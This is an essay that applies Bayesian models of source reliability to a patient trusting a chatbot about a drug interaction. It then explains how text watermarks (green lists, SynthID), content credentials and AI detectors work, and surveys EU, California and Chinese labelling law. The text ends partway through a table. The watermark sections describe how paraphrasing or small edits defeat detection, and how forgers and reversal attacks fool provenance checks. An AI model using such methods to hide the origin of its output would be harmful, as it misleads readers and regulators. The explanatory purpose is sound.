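Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, asked how far a scientist should believe an instrument that may not be working. Philosophers and psychologists have since applied their model to speakers, and it fits a chatbot about as well. It needs three numbers:

- *h* is the chance that the claim is true, judged before the source has made it.
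- *r* is the chance that the source is reliable.
- *a* is the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway.

In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one ignores it, like someone who answers by tossing a coin. So there are two ways to hear a claim. Either it is true and the source is reliable, which has a chance of *h* × *r*, or the source is unreliable and happens to make the claim, which has a chance of (1 − *r*) × *a*. A reliable source's claim is certainly true, but an unreliable source's claim is only as likely as it was before. The hearer's new belief in the claim is the chance of hearing it when it is true, divided by the chance of hearing it at all:

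*h* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*) ÷ (*h* × *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*)

Her new trust in the source is the chance of hearing the claim from a reliable source, divided by the same total:

*h* × *r* ÷ (*h* × *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*)

Say that *r* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.5 for the chatbot. It would then be right on 90% of questions, because it is right whenever it is reliable and half the time when it isn't. Because of the leaflet, the patient thinks there is only a 20% chance that the drugs are safe together. In 1,000 cases like hers, the chatbot would say "safe" this often:

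| Chatbot says "safe" | Drugs are safe | Drugs are not safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Unreliable | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Either | 180 | 80 | 260 |

The drugs are safe in 180 of the 260 cases, so her belief should rise from 20% to 69%. But the chatbot is reliable in only 160 of them, so her trust in it should fall from 80% to 62%. If she had expected the answer, perhaps because her doctor knew about the first drug when prescribing the second, her belief might have started at 80%. It would then rise to 97%, and her trust would rise to 86%.

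Trust in a source rises when its claim was more likely to be true than an unreliable source was to make it. This matters for chatbots that tend to reassure people. If an unreliable chatbot would say "safe" 90% of the time, even hearing the answer she expected should lower a user's trust slightly, to 78%.

Suppose she also consults a rough interaction table, which passes 90% of safe pairs and 30% of dangerous ones, and whose mistakes are independent of the chatbot's. Her pair passes. The table would pass 162 of the 180 safe cases and 24 of the 80 dangerous ones, so her belief in the surprising answer rises from 69% to 87%. Her trust in the chatbot also recovers, to 77%. If the pair had failed, her belief would have dropped to 24% and her trust to 22%.

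The arithmetic is easier with odds. She starts at 1 to 4 that the drugs are safe. The chatbot calls 90% of safe pairs safe, but it also calls 10% of dangerous pairs safe, so its answer multiplies the odds by 9. The table multiplies them by 3. The odds become 27 to 4, or 87%, whichever evidence she considers first. Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows that a message and the reliability of its source combine into a single likelihood ratio.

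They also show that a partly reliable source can move belief only so far, however good the evidence it reports. Suppose the chatbot cites a trial whose result was certain if the drugs are safe and had a 10% chance if they are not. If the patient saw the trial herself, it would multiply her odds that the drugs are safe by 10. Hearing about it from this chatbot multiplies them by only 5, because the chatbot may have made it up. If the result had only a 1% chance when the drugs are unsafe, the multiplier would be 8.3 instead of 100, and it can't exceed 9 for any trial the chatbot reports. To raise her odds further, she would have to find the trial through another source.

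### When the source or the content stops mattering

If a test never passes a false claim, every claim that passes is true, even if it came from someone tossing a coin, so learning who made the claim adds nothing. Machine checking of proofs comes close to being such a test.

Most checks are weaker, so the source keeps some of its value. With the rough interaction table, the surprising answer is 87% likely to be true if it came from the chatbot and 43% if it came from a source that knows nothing. With a test that passes every true claim and only one false claim in a thousand, those figures become 99.96% and 99.6%, a difference few people would care about.

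Checking a claim makes the source's reliability irrelevant only if the result of the check doesn't come through that source. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) distinguish a source that endorses a claim from one that passes on evidence. A doctor who diagnoses a disease from a laboratory's report should be less confident if the laboratory sometimes mixes up samples, however good the test is. Similarly, if a chatbot tells a patient that it has looked up her drugs in a database, she is still relying on the chatbot to report accurately what the database contains. She would have a separate check if she opened the database herself.

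Content adds no evidence when the reader can't assess it. If the chatbot's explanation would seem equally convincing to the patient whether or not it was right, reading it should leave her odds unchanged. If she also has no prior opinion, so that *h* is 0.5, her belief after the answer should be 90%, the chatbot's rate of correct answers. Here weighing the evidence and deferring to the chatbot give the same result. But she may mistakenly count the explanation as a check because it seemed to make sense. If she gives it as much weight as the interaction table, she will be 87% sure of a surprising answer when she should be 69% sure.

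### Why fluent prose is worth less than it was

The same reasoning applies to signs of reliability, which are useful only if reliable sources show them more often than unreliable ones do. Writing like an expert used to be such a sign, but Magnus argued that language models have made it uninformative. The model for weighing source and content together can be used to estimate how much a reader loses as a result.

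If 45 of 50 reliable sources write like experts, and only 5 of 50 unreliable ones do, then 90% of the sources that write like experts are reliable. If language models let 45 of the unreliable sources write equally well, the figure falls to 50%. Such text is also easy to produce, so there may soon be more unreliable sources. The last column of the table shows how strongly a reader should believe a surprising claim (with *h* at 0.2 and *a* at 0.5) from a source that writes like an expert.

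| Unreliable sources | Number that write like experts | Chance that an expert-sounding source is reliable | Belief in a surprising claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 45 | 50% | 43% |
| 150 | 135 | 25% | 29% |

The reliable sources are equally reliable in all three rows, but they have lost credibility because readers can no longer tell them from unreliable ones by style. Good prose isn't a sign of unreliability, so readers would be wrong to distrust a claim just because it is well written. They can look instead for signs that are still hard for an unreliable source to produce, such as a reference that exists and supports the claim.

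### Why several chatbots may count as little more than one

How much the patient learns from a second chatbot's agreement depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two models accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ* (0 if they are independent), the chance that both accept the same false claim is

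*p* × *q* + *ρ* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × *q* × (1 − *q*))

Suppose each chatbot wrongly accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, this rises to 1% + 0.56 × 9%, or about 6%. The next table applies this to the 1,000 cases in which the patient expected the drugs to be dangerous, assuming the chatbots also wrongly reject 10% of true claims, with the same correlation.

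| Who says "safe" | Drugs are safe | Drugs are not safe | Share that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Two chatbots, correlation 0.56 | 172 | 48 | 78% |
| Two chatbots, independent errors | 162 | 8 | 95% |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the correlation of 0.56 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A standard formula converts *n* judges with correlation *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent ones: *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*). For these three models, that is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise it above 1.8. Hossain and colleagues caution that the equivalent number summarises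 lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

Other researchers have found much the same thing on very different tasks:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers.
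- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, but the best single model scored 90.5%.
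- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics problems. Every model failed on 5.2% of them, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models predicted. No way of choosing among the models' answers can help with those problems.

Averaging numerical estimates cancels out errors only to the extent that some guesses are too high and others too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 small models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions.

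Some questions are hard for everybody, which could explain part of the correlation but doesn't seem to explain most of it. Kohli's figure for independent judges already allowed for difficulty, and Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for it barely changed the correlation among frontier models on their main test. Panels of people also share fewer errors. On Kohli's questions, ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent votes.

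Choosing models from different companies helps less than one would expect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, whoever made them. Gorbett and colleagues found that, under one way of reading the models' verdicts, pairing different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another way of reading the verdicts, that rate rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

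Disagreement between models is much more informative than agreement. In Kohli's test, the panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and only 63% when at least one model disagreed. Asking a second chatbot is a reasonable way for the patient to find out that there is a problem, but its agreement shouldn't reassure her much.

She could also ask the same chatbot again. This helps in Bovens and Hartmann's model because an unreliable source answers at random each time and will often contradict itself. A second "safe" from the same chatbot would raise her confidence from 69% to 81%. They also give an example in which two reports from one instrument support a hypothesis better than one report each from two independent instruments (80% versus 77%). Unreliable instruments in that example rarely give positive results, so two in a row are good evidence that the instrument works.

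The model fits chatbots worst here. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises it for treating unreliable sources as if they answered at random. A chatbot that has learned a misconception may repeat it every time, in which case a second answer adds nothing and the patient should stay at 69%. She can catch some errors by asking separately whether the drugs are safe together and whether they are dangerous together, because if the chatbot says yes to both, one answer must be wrong. But Gorbett and colleagues point out that a chatbot can also be consistently wrong, calling the false statement true and the true one false, which looks the same as answering both correctly.

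### Whether people weigh sources this way

Textbooks on critical thinking have often treated appeals to authority as fallacies, and psychologists of persuasion have tended to treat source and content as alternatives. On one influential theory, people examine the arguments if they care about a question and otherwise go by who is speaking. If the source's reliability and the strength of the content combine by multiplication, better evidence should make more difference when a reliable source reports it. If people added the two instead, better evidence would make the same difference whoever reported it.

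Hahn and colleagues tested this with 97 sixth-form students in South Wales. The students read short dialogues in which one person tried to convince another, for instance that a new drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The speaker cited one experiment or fifty, and had read about this evidence either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the listener should be, from 0 to 10. Both the source and the number of experiments made a clear difference, and fifty experiments reported in *Science* were more convincing than the two separate effects would predict.

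In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink called FIZZ would give them energy, before and after reading an argument for that claim. The argument was strong, weak or very weak, and came from either an independent consumer watchdog or the same circular email. Hahn and colleagues again report the multiplicative pattern. But the experiments don't show that people get the amounts right, because nobody can say exactly how many points out of 10 a circular email deserves.

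Collins and colleagues looked at both directions of the relationship: what a source does to belief in a claim, and what a claim does to trust in its source. People rated claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", and then rated them again after learning who had made them. In this example it was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Other participants rated the speaker before and after hearing the claim, which was either surprising or expected (for a cough, plenty to drink). The researchers ran the study first mostly with people from Lund University's mailing lists and then with paid online workers. These were the average changes on a scale from 0 to 10:

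| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in the source, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the source, surprising claim | −1.12 | −0.20 (unclear) |

The first two rows come from 99 people in the first study and 79 in the second. The last two come from different people, 131 in the first study and 79 in the second. The final figure is too uncertain to show whether surprising claims lowered trust in the second study.

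A third experiment, with 416 participants, included no mention of reliability. Participants overheard a speaker make a surprising claim or an expected one, or heard nothing, and then rated an unrelated claim by the same speaker. They found it 0.64 points more convincing after an expected claim than after a surprising one. So people seem to judge a speaker by what the speaker says, and to carry that judgment over to unrelated claims, without being asked.

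Participants became less inclined to believe a claim after hearing it from an unreliable source. This doesn't fit Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which an unreliable source's claim provides no evidence either way. A rival model by the philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allows for this result because it includes sources that are wrong more often than chance. It is sensible to treat a known liar this way, but the unreliable sources listed in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the first study, were not known liars. One was a five-year-old with a toy weather station. A child's unreliable guess about the June temperature in Stockholm gives little reason to think the temperature was something else.

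### Missing numbers and entrenched errors

One objection is that nobody has these numbers. The patient can't say whether *r* is 0.8 or 0.6, and the value makes a big difference. If she starts at 20%, the chatbot's answer should take her to 50% if *r* is 0.6 and to 91% if it is 0.95.

Anyone with a list of known interactions can measure how often the chatbot calls safe pairs safe and how often it calls dangerous pairs safe. She needs these two rates, but not *r* and *a* separately, to work out how far to believe the claim. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because if nine in ten of the test pairs are safe, a chatbot that always says "safe" will be right 90% of the time and its answer will be worthless. She also needs her prior belief, which is harder to estimate because it depends on how well she remembers the leaflet and how often such warnings matter.

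Rough numbers are often good enough for a decision. In the range above, the chatbot's answer of "safe" has a 9% to 50% chance of being wrong. Even 9% is high enough to justify a ten-minute call to the pharmacist. The model's general conclusions, such as the limited value of a second chatbot's agreement, don't depend on exact figures either.

The more serious objection is that judging a source by whether it agrees with you can entrench your mistakes. Suppose someone holds several false beliefs about medicines. A chatbot correctly contradicts three of them in a row, and she initially gives each correction only a 20% chance of being right. If she follows the model exactly, her trust in the chatbot falls from 80% to 62%, then 39%, then 20%. The first correction raised her belief in the chatbot's claim from 20% to 69%, but a fourth would raise it only to 27%. She now distrusts a good source because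 it correctly contradicted her, and she would have come to trust a chatbot that repeated her errors.

Collins and colleagues suspect that distrusting people who make surprising claims contributes to political polarisation, because each side discounts the people who might correct it. They stress that their participants found the claims unexpected but didn't know they were false, and people can encounter unexpected claims far more often than they catch someone in an actual error. Polarisation would be even faster if people treated their opponents' statements as evidence for the opposite, and simulations based on Olsson and Angere's model typically produce groups that split in this way.

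It is still reasonable to judge sources by what they say. Someone who announces that the earth is flat gives you good reason to doubt his other claims. The problem is relying on your own opinion when a better test is available. If the person with the false beliefs had looked up the chatbot's three corrections in a reliable reference book and found them all true, her trust in it would have risen from 80% to 97% under the same model.

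## What watermarks, credentials and detectors can show about origin

A reader has to know the source of a claim to weigh the two together. The patient knows the source when she uses a chatbot, but not when she finds the same paragraph about her drugs on an online forum. A developer can hide a watermark in the words its model writes, software can attach a signed record of origin to a file, and a detector can look for signs of AI writing in text that has neither.

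### How a green-list watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (200 tokens make about 150 English words). At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark influences the picks in a way that someone with a secret key can recognise later.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes one of the simplest schemes:

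1. The software feeds the previous token and the key into a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share is *γ*, which is often a half.
3. The software makes every green token somewhat more likely, and the model picks its next token.
4. For the following token, the software draws up new lists and repeats the process.

Readers notice nothing, because the same word can be green in one place and red in another. A detector that has the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If a passage has *T* tokens and *g* of them are green, the detector calculates

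*z* = (*g* − *γT*) ÷ √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, which is how far chance alone usually moves the count. Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green and *γ* is 0.5. Chance would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so *z* is 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high.

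Longer passages give stronger evidence. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in this example, *z* is 1.9 for a 40-token passage and 6 for a 400-token passage.

The detector's operator has to choose the score at which a passage counts as watermarked. The paper uses a threshold of 4, which gives about 3 false alarms in 100,000 unmarked passages, but a stricter threshold misses more marked text. Suppose a model's watermarked prose is 60% green on average. A 200-token passage needs 129 green tokens to reach a threshold of 4, and only about 11% of the model's passages would have that many. If the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of unmarked passages, 117 green tokens are enough, and about 69% of the model's passages would be detected.

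The scheme works badly where the text leaves little choice of words. If the software multiplies the odds of a green word by 7, the chance of a green word rises from 50% to 88% where green and red words are equally likely. But where the only correct word is red and has a probability of 99.9%, the chance of a green word rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark therefore rarely forces a wrong word, but computer code and exact quotations carry hardly any mark.

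### How SynthID-Text works

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) introduced Google's SynthID-Text, which uses a knockout tournament instead of the lists. Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely to come next.

1. From the key and the last few tokens, the software gives each word a row of random digits, each either 0 or 1, with one digit for every round of the tournament.
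2. It draws the entrants at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times.
3. The entrants meet in pairs. In the first round, a word whose first digit is 1 beats a word whose first digit is 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The second round uses the second digits, and so on.
4. The model writes the word that wins the final.

Suppose "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" has a 0 in a tournament with two entrants and one round. "Grey" wins unless both entrants are "overcast", so its chance rises from 50% to 75%. After a different run of words, the digits might be reversed, giving "overcast" the 75% chance. Over many contexts, each word comes up half the time, as it would without a watermark. But 62.5% of the winning words have a 1, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

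To test a passage, the detector works out the digits again and averages them. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, gives the basic test for *n* tokens and *m* rounds:

*z* = (average − ½) ÷ √(1 ÷ (4*mn*))

With 200 tokens, 30 rounds and an average of 0.53, *z* is about 4.6. Like green lists, the method is weak when only one word fits, because every entrant in the tournament is then that word.

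Anthropic marks the text of its Claude models with a version of this method. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark does not make the writing worse, since it only changes where the randomness comes from. The company cites a test in which Google DeepMind watermarked some of Gemini's answers to users. Users gave these answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down about as often as the unmarked ones.

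### How often a detector finds the watermark

OpenAI's own method, textGrain, also works through word choice. Rijo (2026) reports the company's test results in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to word things. After a quarter of the words were changed, it found the watermark in only 17% of passages.

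The arithmetic of green lists shows how changing a quarter of the words can do so much damage. Suppose an editor replaces 50 scattered words in the 200-token passage that had 130 green tokens. Whether each new word is green is now a matter of chance, and so is whether the word after it is green, because a word's list depends on the word before it. Half the passage therefore loses its mark, the expected number of green tokens falls to about 115, and *z* falls from 4.2 to 2.1. textGrain may differ in its details, but any watermark in the words becomes weaker as people change the words.

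A watermark would be hard to detect in the paragraph about the patient's drugs even if nobody had edited it. The paragraph is probably shorter than 200 tokens, and much of it consists of drug names and facts that the model can't vary.

A detected watermark shows who chose the words, but the ideas may have come from someone else. If a pharmacist writes a leaflet in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word. If she writes in English and Claude corrects only her punctuation, there may be too few changes for a detector to find a watermark. If a forum user retells Claude's answer in his own words, his post has no watermark, although everything in it came from Claude.

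The patient can't run the test. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, partly because it worries about false alarms and missed watermarks. Anthropic limits access to some businesses and to bodies such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and schools, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT. Somebody would have to try every company's detector to find out whether any major chatbot wrote the forum post, and would still miss models whose developers add no watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and the results so far seem to support that description.

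### What a content credential proves

Content credentials rely on cryptography, so checking one doesn't involve statistics. Most follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft helped to found. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), explains how the standard works and where it fails.

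A camera, an editing program or an AI system writes a manifest, which is a list of statements about the file, such as what made it, when, and how it was later edited. The software adds a hash of the file to the manifest, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one pixel. It then signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate links that key to the signer, which may be a company, a news organisation or a particular model of camera.

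To check the credential, a program confirms that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted signers. It then recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If every check passes, the file has not changed since the holder of the signing key signed it, and the statements in the manifest are the ones the signer made.

This doesn't prove that those statements are true. A newspaper could sign a photograph and give the wrong date for it. Young and colleagues say that trust in the content depends on how much one trusts the signer. A credential is like the pharmacist's signature on her letter in this respect.

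Credentials are of little use for text. A PDF or an Office document can store them, but they are lost when someone copies a paragraph into a forum. Images lose them easily too, because a screenshot is a new file. Young and colleagues largely set text aside because copied text loses its credentials and because paraphrasing weakens all text watermarks, which also work less well on short passages. They concentrate on images, audio and video, where the methods are more reliable.

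### When Microsoft would trust the result

Young and colleagues looked for a combination of methods that would allow a checker to confirm a file's recorded origin and edits with certainty. They considered files that carry a credential and a watermark, and whose maker has also stored a "fingerprint", a rough description of the content that survives small edits. Allowing for errors and attacks, they counted 60 possible combinations of results. Only 20 of these gave what they call high confidence, and all 20 came down to one of two situations:

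- The credential is still attached, its signature is valid, and the hash matches.
- The credential is missing, but a watermark in the file leads the checker to a stored copy of it, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

In the second route, the watermark only has to carry a reference number, because the signed record provides the proof. But if the hash doesn't match, somebody has changed the file, and the checker can't be sure how much. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results by default and leaving weaker signals, such as a matching fingerprint, to forensic experts.

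High confidence also depends on where the signing took place. A company can protect the keys in its own data centre fairly well, but the owner of a laptop can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Ordinary cameras without an internet connection have the same problem unless they contain secure hardware. The C2PA standard now lets certificates record how secure the signing device was, but there is no settled way yet to show this to readers.

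Marks can also be lost or forged, and Young and colleagues expect that attackers with the resources of a government could defeat all three methods. They are particularly worried about "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. For example, someone might use an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph of a protest. The credential would record that AI had changed part of the image, but if a website shortens this record to the label "AI", viewers may conclude that the protest never happened. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because the record is accurate. Young and colleagues propose showing viewers the original image and the area that changed, so that they can see how little the edit matters.

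An attacker can give a synthetic image a false record of having come from a camera. The defence is to keep the list of trusted signers up to date, which works only after someone has discovered the fraud.

### Detectors that look for signs of AI

Most text has no credential and no watermark that a reader can test, so people often turn to detection software such as Pangram. These programs look for habits common in AI writing. Anthropic mentions frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". People can pick up the same habits, and developers can train models out of them. The SynthID-Text paper warns that such detectors do poorly on kinds of text they haven't met before and may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that the European Union's guidance for AI companies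 does not yet treat forensic detection as reliable enough.

For images and video, Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's detectors are right about 95% of the time when the content comes from a known AI system and nobody has tried to evade detection. Off-the-shelf image detectors have scored below 70% on difficult tests. Under deliberate attack, some detectors have caught fewer than 30% of fakes. Young and colleagues also point out that people trust a better detector more, so its remaining mistakes do more harm.

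Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the text it flags if AI text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. In 10,000 texts, the results depend heavily on how many of them AI wrote:

| | 1% written by AI | 10% written by AI | 50% written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged | 90 | 900 | 4,500 |
| Human texts flagged | 99 | 90 | 50 |
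| Share of flagged texts that are AI | 48% | 91% | 99% |
| Share of unflagged texts that are AI | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The detector is equally good in every column. A teacher whose students rarely use AI would be wrong about half the time if she accused everyone it flagged. An editor whose inbox is half AI text could rely on a flag, but about one in eleven of the unflagged texts would still be from AI.

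If a false accusation does serious harm, it is usually better to reduce false alarms than to catch more AI text. A detector that catches only half of AI texts but wrongly flags 3 in 100,000 human texts would flag 50 AI texts in the first column and, on average, fewer than one human text. Watermarks have an advantage here because the operator can calculate the false-alarm rate from the test itself. For a detector that relies on style, the rate can only be measured on a sample of human writing, which may not resemble the essay a teacher is checking.

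### Why origin matters more for a recording than for a statement

Suppose a forum user tells the patient that the leaflet for her second drug contains no warning about the first. The claim could be true whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and she can check it by reading the leaflet. Now suppose the user posts what looks like a photograph of the leaflet. The image is strong evidence of what the leaflet says if a camera took it, even if the user is a stranger with a grudge, but it is no evidence if an image generator made it.

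A photograph is evidence because of how it was made. Light from the leaflet reached the sensor, so if the leaflet had contained a warning, the picture would have shown it. But a statement depends on somebody's beliefs and choices, and the hearer already knows that these can go wrong.

The philosopher Don Fallis explains the threat from deepfakes (realistic AI-made recordings of things that never happened) in terms of how much information a video carries. This depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the video is to appear if the event happened than if it didn't. If a video emerges 1 time in 10 when a politician takes a bribe, and a convincing fake emerges 1 time in 10,000 when there was no bribe, then seeing a video multiplies the odds of a bribe by 1,000. If fakes become easier to make and emerge 1 time in 100, seeing a video multiplies the odds by only 10, even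 if that video is genuine.

Regina Rini, also a philosopher, calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because they help keep testimony honest. People can use a recording to settle a dispute about what someone said, and speakers who know they may be recorded have a reason to be careful. On her view, doubts about recordings could also make ordinary testimony less reliable, because liars would have less to fear.

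If a trusted camera's signature remains very hard to forge, a video with this credential can provide about as much information as an ordinary video used to. Young and colleagues therefore expect attention to shift from marking what is synthetic to certifying what is real. Several new cameras and phones, including Google's Pixel 10, already sign their pictures. Young and colleagues also warn that as signed media becomes common, people may start to dismiss anything unsigned, including footage of atrocities from witnesses who had no suitable phone or no connection.

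### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act now requires marks on AI text. Article 50 of the Act places different duties on different parties:

- People who use a chatbot must be able to know that they are dealing with an AI.
- Providers, the companies that develop AI systems, must mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate in a form that machines can read. The marks have to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible.
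- Deployers, the organisations that use those systems in their work, must visibly label deepfakes and any AI text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The labelling duty for text does not apply if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

These duties began on 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market, while newer systems had to comply from August (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The extra time has now run out. A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban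 Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

The Act doesn't specify a technique. For guidance, companies can turn to a voluntary code that the Commission published on 10 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Garina explains that no single technique meets all of the Act's requirements, so the code calls for providers to combine several, such as watermarks and signed metadata, and to offer a way of detecting them. By the end of July, the code had about 190 signatories. Search Engine Journal reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the section for providers.

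The code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking, a threshold that Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports the drafters set after discussions with the main providers. A typical answer to the patient's question could therefore legally go without a watermark. Companies also differ in where they watermark text. Anthropic marks the output of its supported models worldwide, whereas OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU and lets business customers elsewhere switch the watermark on.

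A hidden mark doesn't relieve the publisher of its duty to tell readers that content is AI-generated. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* points out that the Commission has said so explicitly for deepfakes. A health website that published the chatbot's paragraph as advice to the public would probably need a visible label, unless an editor had reviewed the text and the site took responsibility for it. This exemption fits the view that someone must answer for a claim, since the law no longer requires a label once a person has vouched for the text. But the editor might not know any pharmacology, and readers would have no label to prompt them to ask.

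California's AI Transparency Act covers images, audio and video but not text. According to a January 2026 description by Young and colleagues, the act requires large AI providers from August 2026 to offer a visible label, include a hidden record of the provider's name, the system's version and the date, and give the public a free detection tool. Large online platforms must start showing these records in January 2027, and makers of cameras and recorders must offer to add them from 2028.

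China began requiring labels on some AI content with its "deep synthesis" rules, which also forbid people to remove or conceal the labels. Further measures, in force since September 2025, require many services to put a visible notice at the beginning, middle or end of AI-generated text and to add a hidden record to file metadata. Of the three systems, an ordinary reader is most likely to learn that a machine wrote a paragraph under China's, because she can see the notice without a detector.

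### What to conclude from a mark or its absence

If a fact-checker finds Claude's watermark in the forum post, the patient has good evidence that Claude chose most of the words. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* stresses that this is a fact about the text's origin, not its truth. It can still affect what she should believe, but only through what she knows about Claude's reliability.

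Learning that the answer came from Claude may even raise her trust in it. If she had assumed the poster was guessing, the post should not have changed her mind, but now she should give the answer as much weight as if she had asked Claude herself. If she had thought a pharmacist wrote the post, the discovery should probably lower her confidence.

Even then, the poster could have deleted the word "not" from "not safe together". This would reverse the meaning but barely affect the watermark, which depends on the whole passage. Watermarks survive small edits, which makes them useful for finding AI text but a poor guarantee that the text still says what the AI wrote. A credential on a signed PDF would expose such a change, because the hash would no longer match.

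Claude's watermark also doesn't show which model was involved, and Anthropic's list of marked models runs from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, so the patient wouldn't know which model's error rate to look up. California's hidden records would include the version, but the law doesn't require them for text.

A watermark can be more useful when the same claim appears in several places. If five websites say the drugs are safe to take together, and the text on all five carries the same company's watermark, the patient should suspect that she has one source instead of five.

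A missing mark usually shows very little. The text may be too short, somebody may have reworded it, or it may come from a model without a watermark. Suppose AI wrote half of the posts on the forum, and people edited them about as heavily as in OpenAI's test. Suppose also that a detector finds only 17% of these AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. If it finds nothing in a post, the chance that AI wrote that post falls from 50% to 46%. Even if the patient were certain that a person had written the post, she would still need to find out whether that person knew anything about her drugs.

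## How labels on AI-generated content change what readers believe

Suppose a health website copies the chatbot's paragraph and labels it "AI-generated". The patient now knows where the words came from without needing a detector, and she will probably trust them less. The label protects her if the paragraph is wrong about her drugs, but keeps her from believing something true if it is right.

### Trusting less and judging better

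Readers can become more sceptical without improving their discernment, which is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose readers see 100 true posts and 100 false ones, and without labels they believe 70 of the true posts and 40 of the false ones. If a label makes them believe ten fewer of each, they are more sceptical but no more discerning. Their discernment improves if a label instead reduces the number of false posts they believe from 40 to 20 while they still believe 70 true ones.

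| | True posts believed | False posts believed | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
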